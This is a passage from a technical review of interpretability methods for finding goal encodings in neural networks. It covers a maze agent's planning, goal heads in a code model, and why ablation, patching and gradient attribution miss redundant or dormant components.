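The agent also generally prefers shorter routes, having lost 0.1 in reward for each step during training, but this preference has no activation of its own. The path activations do not reflect route length. The agent takes shorter routes because activity spreading along them connects sooner, so an experimenter looking for an encoded step penalty would find nothing to ablate. Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless consider the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a learned goal.

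Their results also suggest caution about using probes to locate an end. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits along the directions a probe had learned. The researchers explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### Goals in language models

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) looked for encodings of the next task in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model that writes code. Each prompt listed two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. It found 122 attention heads, called goal heads, whose combined output identifies the next task. Copying this output from a run on a Python program into a run on a C++ program usually made the model carry out the same task in C++.

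In one test, the goal heads could attend to the description of the next task but about 93% of the heads in the upper layers could not, and the model could still mostly do the task. In a second test, only the 122 goal heads were blocked from attending to the description, and the model could again mostly do the task. Performance fell sharply only when a larger set of 250 heads was blocked. The goal heads are thus sufficient but not necessary, as one would expect if other heads carry the same information. The two tests don't show whether those other heads already carried it in the intact model or took over when the goal heads were blocked.

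Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model frequently rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works out what remains, rather than carrying its current goal forward from word to word. If so, an experimenter who erases the goal at one word may find it restored at the next, even though no backup component exists. To prevent this, the experimenter would have to keep erasing the goal throughout the run or block the model's access to the prompt.

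The tasks in these prompts are separate items on a list, so none is a means to another. The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues come closer to a means-end case because they include a key that can be useful or useless. In one version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the key was removed from the same grids. Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's activations retained more about the layout before it reasoned about its move and more about the next action afterwards, so an ablation at one moment could miss what the network encodes at another.

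Neither study measures how much of a subgoal's value passes through an encoded end. As of October 2026, no study of a language-model agent appears to have done so.

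## Why testing one component at a time fails, and the first corrections, 2024 to 2025

Most of the experiments described so far changed one component, or one known group of components, and recorded the effect on the output. In 2024 and 2025, researchers identified which causes such tests miss and which they wrongly detect, and developed the first partial corrections. They studied language models and toy networks, so applying their results to the value of a subgoal is again an inference.

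### Causes that are each enough

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which interpretability research mostly takes for granted. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so the breakage depends on neither throw. This is called *overdetermination*. Ablating one component is the same kind of test, so it shows no effect when another component is enough to produce the same result.

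Mueller argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but that redundancy is common in neural networks, where many neurons feed each later component. In one of Mueller's examples, either of two neurons can bring a third close to its ceiling, so removing one changes little. The maze network with two active duplicates works this way if a later component $B$ adds up the two encodings, $P$ and $Q$, which are each 1 with a chest and 0 without one:

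$$B = P + Q, \qquad Y = 4 + 6\min(B, 1)$$

With a chest, $B$ is 2. Ablating either encoding lowers $B$ to 1, which is enough to keep the key's value at 10. The value therefore looks independent of the chest, although its true goal dependence is 60%.

Dormant backups are easier to find than active duplicates, because an experimenter can remove the primary component and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. When the duplicates are active, the first search finds nothing to remove, so the experimenter may have to test sets of components without knowing where to start.

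Narrow test inputs can also make different components look like duplicates, as Wang and colleagues suspected. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, but they seem interchangeable on some questions because both make a model more likely to name a country. Similarly, one channel in an agent might detect chests and another the kind of room where chests always stood during training. Only the first encodes the end, but the experimenter would need mazes with chests in other rooms to tell the two apart.

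Testing one component at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss a few causes. Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If training encodes ends more redundantly than habits, for example, single ablations would consistently make subgoals look more terminal than they are.

It was unclear in 2024 how often this happens. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expects that several causes of one effect will usually add up, so each can be detected.

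### Why a chain of dependence can break

Testing one link at a time is not a safe way around the problem, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In the network above, ablating $P$ changes $B$, and setting $B$ to zero changes the key's value. $P$ does matter for the key, but these two results alone don't prove it. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

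A network can have the same structure. Suppose the chest's encoding $E$ activates two components, $G$ and $H$. $G$ adds 6 points to the key's value and $H$ subtracts 6, so the key's value stays at 10 when $E$ is ablated or the chest is taken out of the maze. But $G$ depends on $E$, and ablating $G$ alone lowers the key's value to 4. Someone who tested only these two links would wrongly conclude that the agent values the key because of the chest.

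In both networks, each link holds and ablating the chest's encoding has no effect on the key, but the true goal dependence is 60% in the first and 0% in the second. Removing the chest from the maze shows the difference, because the key's value falls to 4 in the first network and stays at 10 in the second. The second result covers only the mazes tested, since the key's value would depend on the chest in any maze where $H$ stayed inactive.

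Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that dependence carries through a chain. The first component must be able to set the middle one to any of its possible values, and every path from the first to the last must go through the middle one. The network with duplicates fails the first condition, because $P$ can't bring $B$ down to 0 while $Q$ is active. The network with $G$ and $H$ fails the second, because the path through $H$ bypasses $G$. Mueller thinks these conditions will rarely hold for individual neurons or attention heads. All paths are more likely to pass through a layer's entire internal state, which favours editing whole layers, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese vector.

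Link-by-link tests are still useful for finding components. An earlier study of a small Pythia model had found a component that helps continue numbered lists, but nothing that seemed to feed it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this component instead of on the model's output, and found detectors for particular numbers in the first layer, lists of numbers in the second, and increasing sequences in the third. Measuring effects on an intermediate component would also help with duplicated ends. Ablating either $P$ or $Q$ leaves the key's value at 10 but halves $B$, so an experimenter who already knew about $B$ would find both.

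### Dormant pathways

A test can also make a component look more important than it is. Researchers often suspect that a network stores information along a direction in its activations, not in a single neuron. To test a direction, they can replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (p' - p)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the current run, $v$ is a unit vector, $p$ is the component of $h$ along $v$, and $p'$ is the component along $v$ of the activation from another run.

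Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that such a patch can work through a pathway the network wasn't using. They call a direction *causally disconnected* if no value along it affects the output. A *dormant* direction has almost no effect at the values normal inputs produce, but can have a large effect at other values. Adding a disconnected direction to a dormant one can produce a direction that seems to carry real information. The disconnected part differs between the two runs, and the patch turns this difference into activity along the dormant part.

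Three hidden neurons are enough to show this. Let $x$ be 1 if the maze contains a chest and −1 if it does not, and let

$$h = (x,\; x,\; 0), \qquad Y = 7 + 3\,(h_1 + 2h_3)$$

The first neuron carries information about the chest to the output. The second holds the same information, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The third has a strong connection to the output, but its activation is always zero. The key is worth 10 with a chest and 4 without one.

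We take a run with a chest, where $h = (1, 1, 0)$, and patch in values from a run without one, where $h' = (-1, -1, 0)$. We patch along the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the second and third neurons equally. Then $p = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $p' = -1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt{2}\,v = (0, -1, -1)$. The result is $(1, 0, -1)$, and the key's value falls to $7 + 3(1 - 2) = 4$. The table compares this with other patches between the same two runs.

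| What the experimenter patches | Neurons after the patch | Key's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 10 |
| First neuron | (−1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Second neuron | (1, −1, 0) | 10 |
| Third neuron | (1, 1, 0) | 10 |
| Second and third neurons, both in full | (1, −1, 0) | 10 |
| Equal mixture of the second and third | (1, 0, −1) | 4 |

Patching along the mixture has the same effect as patching the first neuron, even though the first neuron still registers a chest. The experimenter correctly measures a goal dependence of 60% but has found the wrong encoding.

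The estimate is also wrong for a slightly different network, in which the first neuron is disconnected and $Y = 10 + 6h_3$. The key is now worth 10 whether or not there is a chest, so its goal dependence is zero. But the same patch sets the third neuron to −1, which lowers the key's value to 4 and makes the key look 60% dependent on the chest. Patching can therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

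Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. The model uses a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and they searched one MLP layer for the direction that best transferred this signal between sentences. Patching along that direction lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% once they removed the disconnected part. Patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. For a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, removing the disconnected part only shrank the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

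They found a direction with a strong effect even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so steering the output through a layer is weak evidence of what that layer normally does. They also found the illusion in a larger GPT-2 model's recall of facts and expect it to be common, though they argue this only informally. They recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking a direction's role by other means.

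Searching for a "chest direction" by maximising the drop in the key's value is especially risky, because a dormant pathway that lowers the value also meets the search criterion. Patching the whole component is a useful but inconclusive check, because a layer may contain both a real encoding and a counterweight that cancels it. The whole-layer patch would then show no effect even though the direction is genuine.

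### Noising and denoising

Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it is inactive. The first test, *noising*, puts a value from a corrupted input into a normal run. The second, *denoising*, puts a value from a normal run into a corrupted one. In the maze, the corrupted input is the maze without a chest, so noising measures the indirect effect when the chest is present, and denoising measures it when the chest is absent.

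Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what each test detects. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The table shows the tests applied to two chest encodings in networks where the key is worth 10 with a chest and 4 without one.

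| Gate | Key's value | Loss from noising one | Gain from denoising one | Loss from noising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $4 + 6PQ$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| OR | $4 + 6\max(P, Q)$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| ADDER | $4 + 3P + 3Q$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Noising detects the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, and denoising detects the inputs to OR and ADDER gates. Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to lose OR inputs. How many they lose depends on how they search:

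- A step-by-step search removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. After it has removed one input to an OR gate, the other becomes necessary, so it keeps one of the two. The order of the search determines which.
- A learned mask starts with all the connections and optimises for a small circuit that reproduces the output. It also keeps one OR input, and the mask's starting values determine which.
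- A gradient estimate assesses each connection while all the others are intact, and finds neither input.

Chen and colleagues confirmed these differences in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, which they set up to act as each gate in turn.

They correct for this by running both tests and combining the results. For the step-by-step search and the gradient estimate, they add the two scores for each connection. For the learned mask, they fit one mask for each test and average the two. They can also identify the gates by comparing the two resulting circuits. A connection that appears only with noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only with denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears with both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two circuits need to be about the same size, since otherwise many ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

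They tested the method on GPT-2 small with three language tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found with both tests damaged performance noticeably more than removing one of the same size found with noising alone, so the circuits found with both tests were more complete. The difference was largest for the gradient estimate.

The combined circuits also varied less from run to run than the noising circuits. On the two-name task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of noising circuits differed by about 22 more connections than pairs of combined circuits under the step-by-step search, 90 more under the learned mask, and 5 more under the gradient estimate. The combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits, and were clearly better only with the gradient estimate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is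 mostly theoretical.

They also found that the inputs to each OR gate in the two-name circuit almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected of duplicates. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits Mueller's expectation that causes mostly add up. If ends work the same way, most of their influence would come from additive carriers, which a thorough search can find one at a time. But they tested only next-word tasks in one small model.

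Even the combined test can miss redundancy. Suppose an agent encodes the chest in three places and values the key at 10 if at least two of them are active, and at 4 otherwise. Noising one encoding leaves two active, so the value stays at 10. Denoising one in a maze without a chest activates only that one, so the value stays at 4. Neither test finds any of the three encodings, although together they account for the full 6-point difference. Both tests also miss a dormant backup, because it is inactive in the normal run and copying its inactive value into another run has no effect.

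Finding duplicates doesn't measure goal dependence either, because the gains from denoising each one again add up to twice the correct amount.

### Effects that cancel in the gradient

Testing components one at a time is also expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, each with its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

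$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{normal}})\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}$$

It multiplies the change in a component's activation $n$ by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in $n$.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways this estimate can miss important components. The first is saturation, where a small change has little effect but the full change has a large one. They reduce this problem in attention layers by recomputing the attention weights exactly. The second is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose ablating a component directly causes a loss of 6 points, and later components make up 5.5 of them, so the net loss is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the recovery by 9%, the estimated recovery is 5.995 and the estimated net loss is 0.005, a hundredth of the true value.

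Their correction, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its normal value, as path patching does. If the recovery comes through one later layer, blocking that layer reveals the full loss of 6. GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

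The result is a score for ranking components, not a measurement of either effect. In a four-layer network, the component in the example scores about 2, while its total effect is 0.5 and its direct effect is 6. With forty layers, it scores about 0.16, which is still far above 0.005, so the component is more likely to get a proper ablation test.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\*, which combines both corrections, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On one pair of prompts about cities and countries, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. Two of these had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is evidence of cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so cancellation between its direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was missed.

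GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation varies from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching without GradDrop for such averages.

A more basic limitation is that AtP\* estimates the effect of ablating a single component. This effect is zero for an active duplicate, so even a perfect estimate would miss the duplicate. GradDrop doesn't change this because, like path patching, blocking a layer exposes dormant backups but not active duplicates. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that compensation may hide components in ways their evaluation does not count, and suggest that GradDrop partly mitigates this.

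### Gradients for joint ablation

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, instead try to approximate the effect of removing several interacting parts together. They start from a form of self-repair inside one attention head. The head's attention weights sum to one, so if it attends less to one position, it attends more to others.

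Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both indicate a chest and gives almost none to a third that does not. Its output is 1. Ablating the attention score for one of the first two positions moves nearly all the weight to the other, and the output stays at about 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

The gradient fails for the same reason. For the score $a_j$ at position $j$, it is

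$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the model's output, $s_j$ is the attention weight, and $g_j$ is how much the output rises with that weight. The first two positions have the same $g$, so their difference is zero. The third has a different $g$ but almost no weight. The gradient is therefore close to zero even though the first two positions determine the output.

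Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass. One flattens the attention weights before computing their gradient. If the weights are 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, this raises the last to about 7%, so its contrast with the other two counts for more. Another treats the normalisation factor as fixed, which prevents the self-repair through rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described.

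The third change corrects an overestimate. When a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, the gradient estimate includes the input's effect twice. If the input is 3 and the network multiplies 3 × 4 by 3 × 5, the product is 180. Setting the input to zero would reduce the product by 180, but the gradient estimate of that reduction is 360. GIM halves the gradient at such multiplications.

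Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark with four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of the benchmark's scores measures how well circuits of various sizes preserve a model's performance. GIM averaged 2.13 on it, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method with results on every task. On a second score, which ignores whether a component helps or hinders the answer, GIM was about as good as that method. They suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful components from opposing ones, which is a different task from finding duplicates.

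In a separate test, the researchers looked for self-repair among the most important 1% of attention weights. They found it on every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and the data. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone, and the flattened gradient approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. These results are evidence of OR-like redundancy in language models larger than GPT-2 small, although the counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

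Flattening the attention weights, the correction for this redundancy, seems to contribute less than the other two corrections. In one test, the researchers used GIM to identify the input words that mattered most to a model's answer, then measured how much removing those words changed the answer. For one Gemma model on yes-or-no questions, the score was 0.59 with all three corrections. It fell to 0.53 without the flattening, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. For some other models and tasks, leaving out the flattening improved the score.

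GIM also assumes that interacting attention scores always change together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. Suppose a head attends equally to a chest and a gem, and either one alone gives the key its full value. Removing only the chest would leave the key's value unchanged, but GIM's estimate would still assign the chest a large effect, overstating how much the key's value depends on it.

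Flattening the attention weights helps only with duplicates that compete within one attention head. It doesn't help with two heads that encode the same end, or with the duplicated channels in a convolutional network such as the cheese-seeking agent. Experimenters can still miss these duplicates, and when they find them, they have to ablate them together to measure goal dependence.
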